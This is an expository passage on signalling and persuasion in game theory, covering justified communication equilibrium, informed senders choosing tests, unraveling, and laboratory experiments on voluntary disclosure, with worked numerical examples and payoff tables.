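The first of two important assumptions is that receivers are initially trusting. For every signal s and every set K of types, the sender can say "I chose s and my type is in K". The receiver acts as if this were true unless she has already met a sender whose type was not in K who chose s and said the same thing.

The second assumption is that senders play many more times than receivers, as when large firms deal with individual workers. Senders experiment mainly when they are inexperienced, so most receivers meet only senders who have finished experimenting. Experienced senders don't tell a lie that doesn't benefit them, so few receivers hear it and the claim stays credible. If the lie does benefit senders, receivers meet liars and stop believing the claim.

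The result depends on receivers trusting what senders say. Suppose type 2 always prefers to stay out, while type 1 would come in if the receiver recognised it. If new receivers assume that anyone who comes in is type 2, whatever the sender says, type 1 senders learn to stay out. Receivers then see almost nothing that could correct their mistake, and both types can stay out indefinitely.

### Justified types

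As before, let u\*(t) be type t's equilibrium payoff. Let α be any mixture of actions, each of which is a best response to s under some belief, though not necessarily the same belief. Type t is justified for the signal s if some such α satisfies

- u(t, s, α) ≥ u\*(t), and
- u(t′, s, α) ≤ u\*(t′) for every other type t′.

Type t is justified if some response would make it willing to deviate without making any other type strictly better off. If no type meets this condition, all types count as justified. In a justified communication equilibrium, every signal has at least one accompanying statement after which receivers choose only actions that are best under some belief about which justified type sent the signal.

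Clark and Fudenberg prove that only such equilibria can last in their model. Suppose a sender chooses s and truthfully claims to be one of the justified types. For the equilibrium to last, the receivers' response can't make any of these types better off. Such a response leaves all other types strictly worse off, so experienced senders of those types don't make the claim. Most receivers therefore believe the claim, because they have never heard it from a liar.

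This condition can be stricter than D1. In one of Clark and Fudenberg's examples, a firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker, who then chooses how hard to work. The worker wants to match effort to the firm's quality. A firm that doesn't hire gets a payoff of 0.

| Quality of firm | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
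| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium no firm hires, because a worker would assume that any firm that hired was low-quality and would make low effort. This equilibrium survives D1 because D1 compares low-quality firms with only one other type at a time. If a quarter of workers made high effort and the rest low, a low-quality firm would gain 0.25 by hiring, while a medium-quality one would lose 1. If 60 per cent made medium effort and the rest low, a low-quality firm would gain 0.2, while a high-quality one would lose 0.2. So neither of the better types gains from hiring in every case where a low-quality firm does.

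But in each case one of the better types gains even more than the low-quality firm, and Clark and Fudenberg show that a better type gains whenever a low-quality firm is willing to hire, so the low type is not justified. A worker who hears "we are not a low-quality firm" should therefore make medium or high effort, and then every firm wants to hire. Workers would stop believing the claim only if low-quality firms kept hiring and lying. Whenever low-quality firms gained from doing so, a better firm would hire too, so the equilibrium without hiring would already have broken down.

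### Receivers who disagree

Justified communication equilibrium can also keep an equilibrium that D1 rejects. In a variant of the example, workers want to make high effort for medium-quality firms too, and a high-quality firm loses 5 from low effort instead of 2. With the workers' new payoffs, no belief makes high and low effort equally attractive without making medium effort better than both. D1 considers only mixtures that a worker with a single belief could choose, so it excludes mixtures of high and low effort. Under the mixtures that remain, medium-quality firms are the keenest to hire, so the worker should make high effort, and the equilibrium without hiring fails.

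In a population, however, workers have different experiences. New workers trust a firm that claims to be good, so they put in high effort. Experienced workers have mostly worked for low-quality firms, so they put in low effort. If 22 per cent of workers put in high effort and the rest put in low effort, a low-quality firm gains 0.10 by hiring, while a medium-quality firm loses 1.36 and a high-quality firm loses 0.38. Low-quality firms therefore experiment with hiring the longest, which keeps experienced workers suspicious. Clark and Fudenberg prove that the equilibrium without hiring can last.

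The outcome need not even be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose a sender that stays out gets 0, and one that comes in gets −2 if the receiver guesses its type correctly and 1 otherwise. The receiver gets 1 for a correct guess, −1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for a compromise. She compromises when she thinks the two types are about equally likely, so no single belief makes both guesses optimal for her. If all receivers held the same belief, at least one type would come in. But if half are convinced that any sender that comes in is type 1, and the other half are convinced it is type 2, each type expects −0.5 from coming in and stays out. The disagreement can last because neither group gets much evidence that it is wrong.

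### Back to the job market

If all types rank every mixture of responses the same way, justified communication equilibrium and D1 select the same outcomes. In Spence's job market, all workers prefer a higher expected wage, so both select the Riley outcome. Suppose one worker in ten has low ability and all workers pool at zero education. A high-ability worker can instead choose education 0.15 and say "I have high ability", while a low-ability worker would not gain by doing the same.

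According to the Stiglitz critique, the low workers will eventually make the same claim. In the learning model, firms would then meet these workers and stop believing it. The pool at zero would still fail, because the model identifies outcomes that can last, and this one has already broken down. A pool at 0.15 could not last either, because high workers could leave it with a claim that firms have not yet found to be false. Clark and Fudenberg say that they "sidestep" the critique, since receivers respond to statements that senders actually make instead of reasoning about hypothetical ones.

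The learning model therefore also selects the Riley outcome when only one worker in a thousand has low ability. Clark and Fudenberg acknowledge that it may seem odd for such a rare type to matter so much. They hold the share of each type fixed and let people's experience grow without limit, so receivers eventually meet even rare types many times. An employer who hires a hundred workers has a 90 per cent chance of never meeting a low-ability worker.

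A bigger problem is that the model needs senders to play more often than receivers, and in Spence's market they play less often. Workers choose their education once or a few times, while firms may hire hundreds of people. Clark and Fudenberg have found no interesting restrictions on which outcomes can last when both sides have equal experience, and they know only that the outcome must be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when receivers have much more. The model fits better when a firm knows how productive a worker's effort will be and signals this by offering a base wage and a share of profits. In Clark and Fudenberg's example of such a market, the selected equilibria are close to the Riley outcome.

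### Statements about a strategy

In *Natural Language Equilibrium I*, Reny (2025) lets senders talk about their strategy, meaning what they would do as each type. Senders know their own strategy, so any such statement is either true or a deliberate lie. The receiver believes an off-path statement unless it could be a rational attempt to deceive.

In the job market with p = 0.1, for example, a worker can leave the pool by choosing education 0.15 and saying "I would choose this only if I had high ability". A low-ability worker could not gain from this lie, so the firm has to believe the statement, and the pool fails. Reny proves that, apart from exceptional payoffs, every outcome of the original game that survives adding language is strategically stable. This justifies stability by what people say instead of by rare mistakes.

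Some doubtful equilibria are strategically stable, including Eső and Schummer's equilibrium in which nobody gets an MBA, so Reny's theorem does not exclude them. Suppose an employee gets an MBA and says "I would do this only if I were quantitative". A non-quantitative employee would lose by saying the same if the employer believed it, but might still lie in the hope of getting the raise, so the employer has an excuse to doubt the claim. Justified communication equilibrium does not exclude the no-MBA equilibrium either, because some mixtures of the raise and the human resources job attract only the non-quantitative type.

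Reny's *Natural Language Equilibrium II* removes this excuse by also requiring the receiver to take any statement literally unless doing so would make it profitable to use the statement deceptively. If the employer takes the MBA holder literally, the MBA holder gets the finance job, which a non-quantitative employee doesn't want. The employer therefore has to believe the statement, and the equilibrium fails.

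The stronger convention also rules out some outcomes in pure communication games, where justified communication equilibrium rules out none. In "I Will Tell You", type 2 would lose by falsely claiming to be type 1, so the receiver must believe the claim. This rules out the babbling equilibrium, as Farrell's test does.

"I Can't Tell You" is a harder case, because the answer depends on which payoff we compare lying with. Type 2 gets 1 by falsely claiming to be type 1. That is less than the 2 it gets from babbling, so by this comparison the receiver must believe the claim, and babbling, the game's only equilibrium, fails. But if type 1 speaks up and type 2 stays silent, type 2 gets 0. Lying is profitable compared with 0, so babbling can survive.

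### When everyone would say the same thing

Talk helps less when all types want to make the same speech. In the hiding game, both types would like to come in if the receiver compromised. The claim "I am type 1 or type 2" is always true, so believing it doesn't rule out either type. Both types are justified, and staying out remains a justified communication equilibrium.

A sender can convey more by stating a strategy. A receiver who believed "I would come in whichever type I was" would keep the prior and compromise. But a sender who planned to come in only as type 1 would also benefit from saying this, so under Reny's original convention the receiver may suspect a lie. The equilibrium is also strategically stable. If a few senders of each type came in by mistake, more type 2 senders could join them until type 2 made up two thirds of the group. The receiver would then be willing to compromise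 only half the time, and neither type would gain by coming in.

The Riley outcome survives for the same reason when low-ability workers are rare. With p = 0.1, both types would prefer pooling at education 0.05. A worker could say "I would choose 0.05 whatever my ability", and the firm would pay 1.9 if it believed this. But a worker who planned to choose 0.05 only if their ability was low would also gain from saying this. Under this convention, the firm can therefore dismiss the statement and pay 1.

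Zeng instead objects that adding talk can create outcomes the original game lacks. In the coordination game, both types can opt in and get 1 if they can tell the receiver which type they are, but without talk they can't both opt in.

This matters little if the sender can talk, since the game without talk was then the wrong model. Clark and Fudenberg point out that talk is available in many of the situations that signalling games describe. But it limits what these results can justify when the sender can't talk, as with a stag displaying its antlers. Even if a speech would be convincing, a silent signal might not be understood in the same way.

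## What changes when an informed sender chooses the evidence?

Many senders can choose what evidence is produced, as well as what to say about it. A car seller picks the garage that inspects the car, and a prosecutor picks the expert who testifies. If they already know the facts, their choice of test is also a signal, and a pool of senders who choose the same test can unravel.

### Choosing a test in advance

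In Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) model of Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a test before learning anything and commits to showing the result. The sender knows no more than the receiver when choosing, so the receiver learns nothing from the choice of test itself.

*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) gives an example with used cars. Thirty per cent of the cars are good, and a buyer will buy only if the chance of a good car is at least one half. No cars sell without a test, and 30 per cent sell with a perfect one. The seller does best with a test that passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones. Of every hundred cars, 30 good ones and 30 bad ones then pass. A car that passes has exactly a one-half chance of being good, so buyers buy all 60.

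In general, let V(q) be the sender's payoff when the receiver ends up believing that the state is good with probability q. A test produces belief q₁ with probability λ₁, belief q₂ with probability λ₂, and so on. Bayes' rule requires these beliefs to average to the prior p, so the sender solves

max Σ λᵢ V(qᵢ) subject to Σ λᵢ qᵢ = p.

The solution is the commitment payoff. In the car example, the receiver's belief is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. If every test is available, an informed sender can't average more than the commitment payoff in any equilibrium, because the receiver's beliefs must still average to the prior. But the sender may average less, because each type now chooses the test that suits it best.

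### An illustration with a perfect test

Suppose the state is good with probability 0.3, and the sender's payoff is the receiver's final belief that it is good. A sender who commits to a test in advance doesn't care which one, because the final belief averages 0.3 under all of them.

Now suppose the sender knows the state, so there is a good type and a bad type, and a perfect test is available. The good type can take the test and get 1, whatever the receiver believes about senders who choose it, because the result reveals the type. The good type must therefore get 1 in every equilibrium, which leaves the bad type with 0. This is the same unraveling as with silent sellers. The sender's average payoff is still 0.3, the same as under commitment, but the good type now gets all of it.

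### A test that is right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose instead that the only test is right 80 per cent of the time in either state, so the good type passes four times in five and the bad type once in five. If both types take it, a pass raises the receiver's belief from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or 0.632, and a fail lowers it to 0.06/0.62, or 0.097.

| Who takes the test | Payoff of good type | Payoff of bad type |
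|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both types | 0.525 | 0.204 |
| Only the good type | 1 | 0 |

The third row is not an equilibrium. If only the good type took the test, the receiver would be certain that anyone who took it was good and would attribute a fail to bad luck, so the bad type would take it too.

The bad type would rather nobody took the test. But once the good type takes it, an untested sender must be bad and gets 0, so the bad type takes it too and gets 0.204. The good type's 0.525 is its payoff when both types take the test. The equilibrium with the test is therefore more persuasive, in Zeng's sense, than the one without it. The reverse comparison fails because if the bad type gave up the test, the good type could keep taking it and get 1.

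Pooling on no test is still a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose the receiver believes that anyone who takes the test is certainly bad. A pass doesn't change this belief, since bad types sometimes pass, so a good type who took the test would get 0 instead of 0.3. A less extreme belief also keeps the good type untested, as long as the receiver, before seeing the result, puts the chance that a test-taker is good at no more than about 12.6 per cent. Better tests don't remove the threat unless they can prove that the state is good. Even if the test were right 99.9 per cent of the time, a receiver who was certain that the sender was bad would dismiss a pass as an error.

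Perez-Richet (2014), in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, finds this contrast in a model where a sender of high or low type wants the receiver's approval and the receiver wants to approve only the high type. If a perfect test is available, the high type is always approved in equilibrium. If no test can ever prove that the sender is the high type, any outcome that both types can produce by choosing the same test can be an equilibrium outcome, because the receiver can assume that a sender who chooses any other test is the low type. Zapechelnyuk (2023), as Titova and Zhang (2025) report in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. The commitment payoff is then attainable, but so are many worse payoffs.

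The intuitive criterion doesn't help, since both types would gain from the test if the receiver took them for the high type. Perez-Richet argues that if the receiver assumes only the high type would choose the test, the low type will want to choose it too, so the receiver has to consider both. In the illustration, only the high type gains from the test when the receiver keeps the prior of 0.3. The receiver could then reasonably hold any belief from 0.3 to 1 about a test-taker, and the high type gains under all of them. Perez-Richet shows that three refinements based on this kind of reasoning select the outcomes that are best for the high type. One is a variant of undefeated equilibrium that, unlike the original, lets the high type break a pool even if the low type prefers the pool.

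D1 also rejects the pool without the test. The bad type would take the test only if the receiver initially believed that a test-taker was good with probability at least 47 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for the good type. D1 therefore requires the receiver to be certain that a test-taker is good. This reason for rejecting the pool is less convincing, because the bad type would also take the test if the receiver held that belief.

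### When the good type has nothing to gain

Suppose the used-car seller now knows each car's quality, cares only about selling it and can choose any test. Every good car already sells under the test that passes three in seven bad cars, so the seller of a good car gains nothing by switching to a perfect test. The seller of a bad car can't gain by switching either, if the buyer takes any other choice of test as a sign of a bad car. Unraveling therefore doesn't start, and the seller can still sell 60 per cent of the cars.

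So an informed sender can still get the commitment payoff if their payoff depends only on whether the belief passes a threshold. The table below compares this case with three smooth payoffs, for a prior of 0.3 and a sender who can choose any test.

| Sender's payoff at belief q | Best test chosen in advance | Commitment payoff | Average payoff of informed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if q ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | Passes all good and 3/7 of bad | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
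| q | Any test | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| q² | Perfect test | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| √q | No test | 0.55 | 0.3 |

In the last row, a sender who commits in advance prefers to leave the receiver uncertain. An informed sender of the good type gets 0.55 without a test and 1 from the perfect test, so it takes the test. This unraveling lowers the average payoff to 0.3, a loss of almost half the commitment payoff.

A limited choice of tests can cause a similar loss even with a threshold. Suppose the car seller can use either a perfect test or one that passes 90 per cent of good cars and 30 per cent of bad ones. Out of every hundred cars, 27 good ones and 21 bad ones pass the second test. That mix is enough to convince a buyer, so a seller who commits in advance chooses the second test and sells 48 cars. But the informed owner of a good car prefers a certain sale to a 90 per cent chance of one and chooses the perfect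 test, so only the 30 good cars sell.

### More than two verdicts

In the judge example from *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022), a prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and can choose any test. The judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below one third, imposes 20 years in prison if it is between one third and two thirds, and imposes 30 years if it is higher. The prosecutor's payoffs from these verdicts are 0, 2 and 3, respectively. Suppose one defendant in six is guilty.

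| Whom the test incriminates | Prosecutor's payoff if defendant is guilty | If innocent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty, 40 per cent of innocent | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| All guilty, 10 per cent of innocent | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Only the guilty | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

A prosecutor who committed in advance would choose the first test, but one who knows the defendant is guilty would prefer one of the others, because a more convincing result brings a longer sentence. This conflict does not arise in the two-verdict version, because the test chosen under commitment already secures the best outcome against a guilty defendant.

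Koessler and Skreta call an outcome interim optimal if no alternative test could credibly attract some types away from it. Let U(t) be the payoff of type t in the outcome and U′(t) its payoff from another test when the receiver responds optimally to belief q about who chose that test. The outcome fails if some test and some q satisfy

U′(t) > U(t) for every type t to which q gives positive probability.

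The first test fails because a prosecutor with a guilty defendant would gain from switching to the perfect test, and a judge who expected only such prosecutors to switch would be right. The other two tests pass. The best interim optimal payoff is therefore 0.75, so unraveling lowers the prosecutor's payoff by a quarter relative to commitment.

Koessler and Skreta prove that an interim optimal outcome always exists and that it is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The commitment outcome is interim optimal if a single receiver has only two actions and the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, but it may not be if the receiver has many actions. In their lobbying example, the lobbyist's payoff is concave. As the number of actions grows, the commitment solution approaches no disclosure, but every interim optimal outcome approaches full disclosure, as in the last row of the table for smooth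 payoffs.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium alone would allow the first test in the judge example, because Koessler and Skreta's definition lets the judge still believe the defendant innocent after a perfect test proves guilt. Perez-Richet instead requires evidence to override beliefs about who chose the test.

A prosecutor may abandon the commitment test without wanting to reveal everything. Suppose that the judge orders an execution when almost certain of guilt, and that an execution gives the prosecutor 0. The perfect test is then worthless to the prosecutor, but the test that incriminates 10 per cent of the innocent still gives the prosecutor 3 if the defendant is guilty. The commitment test therefore fails even though nobody would gain by proving guilt beyond doubt.

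Informed senders can also reveal less than they would have committed to. In another of Koessler and Skreta's examples, the receiver tries to guess the sender's type, and the sender gains only from a wrong guess, which is worth 3 to type 1 and 1 to type 2. Three in four senders are type 1. The best test the sender could commit to in advance identifies a type 1 sender two times in three. Otherwise, the receiver considers the types equally likely and guesses type 2. Under this test, type 1 gets 1 on average and type 2 gets 0, for an overall average of 0.75.

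An informed type 2 gains by choosing an uninformative test unless the receiver responds by always guessing type 2. In that case, type 1 would choose the uninformative test and get 3. At least one type therefore deviates whatever the receiver guesses, so the sender can't achieve the commitment payoff. If nobody reveals anything, the receiver guesses type 1 and the sender averages only 0.25.

### A sender with only a hint

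Senders often have only partial information about the state. Suppose a good state and a bad one are equally likely, and the sender sees a private hint that puts the chance of a good state at either 80 or 20 per cent. The payoff is again the square root of the receiver's final belief, so a sender who had to decide whether to test before seeing the hint would choose not to, and would get 0.71.

A sender with a favourable hint can do better by taking a demanding test. If the test is right 98 per cent of the time and the receiver believes that only senders with favourable hints take it, such a sender gets 0.84. A sender with an unfavourable hint who took the same test would usually fail and get only 0.43, which is less than the 0.45 from admitting to the hint and taking no test. At 97 per cent accuracy, taking the test would yield 0.48, so it would not separate the two kinds of sender. Accuracy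 separates them as education separates workers in Spence's job market, because a more accurate test is worse for a sender who expects to fail. The average payoff falls from 0.71 to 0.65.

Hedlund (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, shows that this holds more generally. When the sender always prefers the receiver to hold a higher belief, every equilibrium that D1 selects either separates the types through their choice of test or reveals the state completely. An earlier working paper by Hedlund, *Bayesian signaling*, reached the same result with the intuitive criterion. In both kinds of equilibrium, the receiver learns at least as much as the sender knew. The sender therefore loses the commitment payoff whenever hiding the hint would have been strictly better.

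Hedlund (2024), in *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion*, attributes separation to single-crossing properties that arise when full disclosure would lower the sender's expected payoff under any shared prior. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, finds that when tests are costly, there is a unique separating equilibrium under D1 if good news is not too costly to obtain compared with bad news. The receiver then learns more because the sender has private information.

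Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, prove that the hint can never raise the sender's average payoff if a perfect test is available and the sender can blur its results. This is because an uninformed sender could commit to a test that reveals whatever the informed sender would reveal.

In their example, a phone retailer earns 12 from selling an advanced phone and 10 from selling either of two cheaper brands. The advanced phone is best for one customer in five. The other customers are split equally between the two cheaper brands, and half of them would value their brand at less than its price. An uninformed retailer with access to every test does best by recommending cheaper phones to the customers suited to the advanced one. This makes its recommendations of cheaper phones more credible, so it can also sell them to some customers who would be better off buying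 nothing. Its average profit is 7.5.

A salesperson who recognises each customer's type can't resist selling the advanced phone for 12. The retailer gains 0.4 per customer on those sales but loses 0.5 on the others, because a recommendation of a cheap phone is now less convincing. Profit falls to 7.4, so the retailer would prefer a salesperson who knew less.

The result reverses if the retailer can test a customer's value for only one of the two cheap brands. Without the salesperson, the retailer may use the wrong test and earns 5. With the salesperson, who knows which test to use, the retailer again earns 7.4. Here, private information raises the payoff above what an uninformed sender could get by committing to a test, even though customers draw conclusions from the choice of test.

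### Statements instead of tests

A sender who can only make true statements has less control than one who can choose a random test. In the car example with two qualities, the seller can't use the statement "this car is good or bad" to sell exactly three in seven bad cars, because if it led to a sale, the owner of every bad car would make it and buyers would stop being persuaded by it. A testing machine can pass some bad cars and fail others at random, but the owner of a bad car won't choose to fail. Titova and Zhang make this point with a prosecutor who faces the same numbers. When informed, the prosecutor succeeds only 30 per cent of the time and can't attain the commitment payoff of 0.6.

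Finer distinctions between states can restore it. Suppose the cars come in ten equally common models, three good and seven bad, and the seller can prove any true statement about the model. The seller can say "this is one of models 1 to 6", of which the first three are good. Buyers again think the chance of a good car is one half, and the seller sells 60 per cent of the cars. A seller with one of the other four models can't truthfully say this, and buyers can treat any other vague statement as being about a bad car.

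Titova and Zhang prove that, when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the commitment payoff is attainable exactly when some optimal outcome satisfies two conditions:

- The outcome is deterministic, so each state always leads to the same action.
- Each type gets at least what it would get by proving the state.

With a continuum of states and only two actions, such an outcome always exists. With three or more actions, the second condition can fail, but doesn't always. In one of their examples, quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the receiver takes a low, middle or high action as expected quality passes one third and two thirds. The sender gets 0 from the low action, 1 from the middle and 3 from the high. The optimal policy pools qualities between 0.17 and 0.23 with all those above 0.44. The average quality in this pool is two thirds, so the receiver takes the high action.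 Qualities between 0.23 and 0.44 get the middle action. Whatever the quality, the sender wouldn't gain by proving it exactly, so the informed sender can still average 2.08, compared with 1.33 under full disclosure.

Unraveling also doesn't start if the sender never gains from proving the state. If a shopper proves how much a product is worth to them, for example, the seller can charge exactly that price. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study games in which the receiver responds to evidence by offering terms of trade, as in monopoly pricing, bargaining and insurance. They find that any combination of payoffs a sender could achieve with commitment can also arise in some equilibrium of the disclosure game.

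### Groups that leave together

These results describe what can happen in equilibrium, and some of the equilibria depend on the receiver interpreting unexpected statements harshly. Gieczewski and Titova call an equilibrium coalition-proof if it passes their test of joint deviations. In such an equilibrium, the sender types divide into groups. The first group is the one that can obtain the highest common payoff with evidence that no other type has, the second is the best group among the remaining types, and so on, as long as each group's payoff is no higher than the last. When sellers can prove their quality, the best seller forms the first group, the second-best seller forms the next, and so on down to the worst.

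In one of their examples, a seller's product has high or low quality and an unrelated feature, A or B, with all four combinations equally likely. If the receiver thinks that quality is high with probability h and that the feature is A with probability a, the seller gets

√h − 8(a − ½)².

Sellers therefore want to look good on quality and reveal nothing about the feature. If all four types stay silent, each gets 0.71, which is also the commitment payoff. A high-quality seller could prove quality alone, but would get −1 if the receiver took this as a sure sign of feature A. That belief supports the silent equilibrium, although high-quality sellers with feature B have just as much reason to prove their quality.

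If both high types announce that they will prove their quality and say nothing about the feature, and the receiver interprets this correctly, each high type gets 1. The low types then get 0, and the average payoff falls to 0.5. Requiring coalition-proofness therefore rules out the commitment payoff here, although an ordinary equilibrium can still attain it.

Gieczewski and Titova also consider senders with rich evidence, who can prove irrelevant labels, so that any fraction of one type can pool with any fraction of another. Even then, the average payoff in a coalition-proof equilibrium is generally below the commitment payoff. If we apply their test to the judge with three verdicts, the guilty cases and a tenth of the innocent ones can form a group that gets a payoff of 3. This rules out the commitment outcome and leaves the prosecutor with at most 0.75, the same limit as under interim optimality.

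### Evidence gathered in secret

A sender may have no private information about the state when choosing a test, but be able to hide the results. The choice of test then reveals nothing about the state, but the receiver has to consider what the sender may have hidden.

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) let the sender run a number of tests that the receiver can't observe and disclose any subset of the results. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it if the chance that it is good is at least three quarters. With commitment, the sender would use one test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones, and would persuade the receiver to adopt the product two thirds of the time.

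Now suppose the sender can run one test with probability one half, two with probability one quarter, and so on. The sender can repeat a stricter test, which passes only a fifth of bad products, and show the receiver a pass if there is one. A third of bad products get at least one pass, as before. The receiver allows for the hidden failures and still adopts after seeing a pass, so the sender keeps the commitment payoff of two thirds.

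Arieli and Stewart prove that the commitment payoff is attainable if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a punishing action. A punishing action is a response to some belief, and the sender never prefers it to the actions in the commitment solution. Such an action always exists if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. But their basic result lets the receiver hold any belief after an unexpected disclosure, even one that the evidence contradicts. If beliefs must be consistent with the evidence, the result requires the stronger condition that the receiver can still punish the sender after any proof.

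The condition holds in the adoption example because a sender who proves that the product is good gets adoption, which the commitment solution already provides. It fails in an example from *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou 2023). A professor whose research is good with probability one fifth seeks a raise from a dean. The dean grants a small raise, worth 1 to the professor, if the research is at least 40 per cent likely to be good, and a big raise, worth 1.2, if it is at least 80 per cent likely. With public tests, the professor would choose one that yields a small raise half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

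If further tests are secret, a professor who passes this one will run a perfect test as well. A favourable result brings the big raise, and the professor can hide an unfavourable one. The dean therefore can't take the first pass at face value. Lou shows that the professor does best with a single stricter test, which passes all good research and one in sixteen bad projects. This earns a big raise 25 per cent of the time and a payoff of 0.3. (Lou's preliminary draft gives the chance as 40 per cent, which doesn't fit the test's pass rates.)

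A sender who publicly commits to a first test can still get less than the commitment payoff if they can also run secret tests. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show that this happens in every equilibrium when the receiver knows little about how many extra tests the sender can run and the sender can gain from selective disclosure after some result of the optimal test.

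Lin and Liu consider a receiver who sees only how often each result occurs, as when a university publishes its distribution of grades. In their version of the used-car market, the seller gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. The seller could fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead, and buyers would still see 60 passes in a hundred. Buyers who anticipate this won't buy at all, so the seller loses the commitment payoff. If the seller cared only about the number of sales, they would gain nothing by swapping the cars, and the original test would remain credible.

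## Do people reason this way in experiments and markets?

When people play these games for money, unraveling can stall because receivers trust silence too much, because senders don't foresee how receivers will reinterpret the message they keep sending, or because there are too few rounds for anyone to learn. In the laboratory, experimenters can distinguish these causes because they know every sender's type and can ask both sides what they expect.

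### Silence about a secret number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran almost the same game as the one with five product qualities. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing, and the receiver then guesses it. Receivers earn more for closer guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is higher. The 324 subjects played 45 rounds with random partners, in one of three versions. In the first, 114 people kept the same role and got no feedback between rounds. In the second, 120 people changed roles at random, again without feedback. In the third, 90 people changed roles and saw the true number and the guess after every round.

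| Share of senders who reported (per cent) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 11 | 42 | 82 | 94 | 97 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 11 | 43 | 78 | 93 | 93 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 11 | 50 | 85 | 96 | 95 |

In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should report it. Senders with a 4 or 5 nearly always did, and about four in five of those with a 3 did, but at least half of those with a 2 did not.

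The receivers' guesses explain why. With fixed roles and no feedback, receivers guessed 2.24 on average when the sender stayed silent, but the true average was 1.73. They also guessed slightly high when a sender reported a 2, so a sender with a 2 could expect a guess of about 2.2 either way and had little reason to report it.

A minority of trusting receivers is enough to produce this. Suppose some receivers take silence to mean 3, the average of all five numbers, while the rest work out the true average among silent senders. If only senders with a 1 or 2 are silent, that average is 1.5. The average guess across all receivers then reaches 2 once a third of them are trusting, and senders with a 2 no longer gain on average by reporting. A sender with a 3 would still gain by reporting unless every receiver was trusting. The guess of 2.24 would result if 40 per cent of receivers took silence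 to mean 3 and the others knew the true average. When Jin and colleagues estimated each person's naivety separately, they found that most people were close to either fully naive or not naive at all.

### Senders foresee more than receivers do

After the last round, subjects said what they thought the other side had done. Senders in fixed roles believed that receivers guessed 2.27 after silence, which was almost exactly right. In all three versions, more than 85 per cent of senders' choices were consistent with their stated beliefs. So senders mostly predicted how receivers would read silence, and withheld a 2 because doing so reduced their earnings little or not at all.

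Receivers were much less accurate. Depending on the version, they thought that 27 to 32 per cent of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42 to 50 per cent had, so they overestimated the number of 2s among the silent senders. In the versions where participants switched roles, the same people were more accurate as senders than as receivers.

Kindness towards senders doesn't seem to explain the high guesses. Jin and colleagues found nearly the same error in further sessions with 212 students at New York University. Later, 26 of these students guessed again when no sender would be paid for the result. Their guesses rose slightly instead of falling, although the sample is too small to be conclusive.

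Senders can expect more scepticism than receivers show. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* compares senders who can disclose one attribute with senders who can disclose two. The senders with two disclosed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious of whatever they left out, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

### What feedback changes

Feedback almost eliminated the receivers' error by the end of the experiment. The table gives the average guess after silence, followed by the true average number.

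| | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33, 1.81 | 2.21, 1.78 | 2.18, 1.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46, 1.88 | 2.25, 1.83 | 2.09, 1.67 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19, 1.90 | 1.90, 1.62 | 1.50, 1.46 |

With feedback, the gap fell from 0.29 to 0.03. People who learned they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time a sender was silent. As the guesses fell, senders with a 2 became more likely to report it, by about one percentage point a round. With fixed roles and no feedback, receivers were as far off in the last 15 rounds as in the first 15.

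Other kinds of help made little difference. Jin and colleagues gave some subjects one more decision at ten times the stakes, and receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings. They showed other subjects how often senders in their session had reported each number over all 45 rounds. Subjects could have worked out from this what silence meant, but their guesses in the next five rounds did not improve. Receivers seem to learn much more readily from their own mistakes than from statistics.

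### Evidence picked from a larger pile

A sender with plenty of evidence doesn't need to stay silent to hide bad news, because some of the evidence will usually be favourable. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared the two ways of hiding bad news. The sender knows whether an urn is red or yellow and draws balls lettered A to D from it. In a red urn, 45 per cent of the balls are As and 10 per cent are Ds, and in a yellow urn these shares are reversed. The sender shows some of the drawn balls to the receiver, who then states the probability that the urn is red. Senders earn more when this probability is higher.

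The 414 subjects played 30 rounds, and the analysis uses the last 15. Senders could show up to a limit of either one or three balls, and they drew either as many balls as the limit, 10 or 50. When they drew a single ball, they showed it 66 per cent of the time, but the theory predicts at least 78 per cent. When senders showed nothing, receivers' guesses were about 10 points too high on a scale of 100. Senders who drew 10 or 50 balls almost always showed something, but they chose which balls to show.

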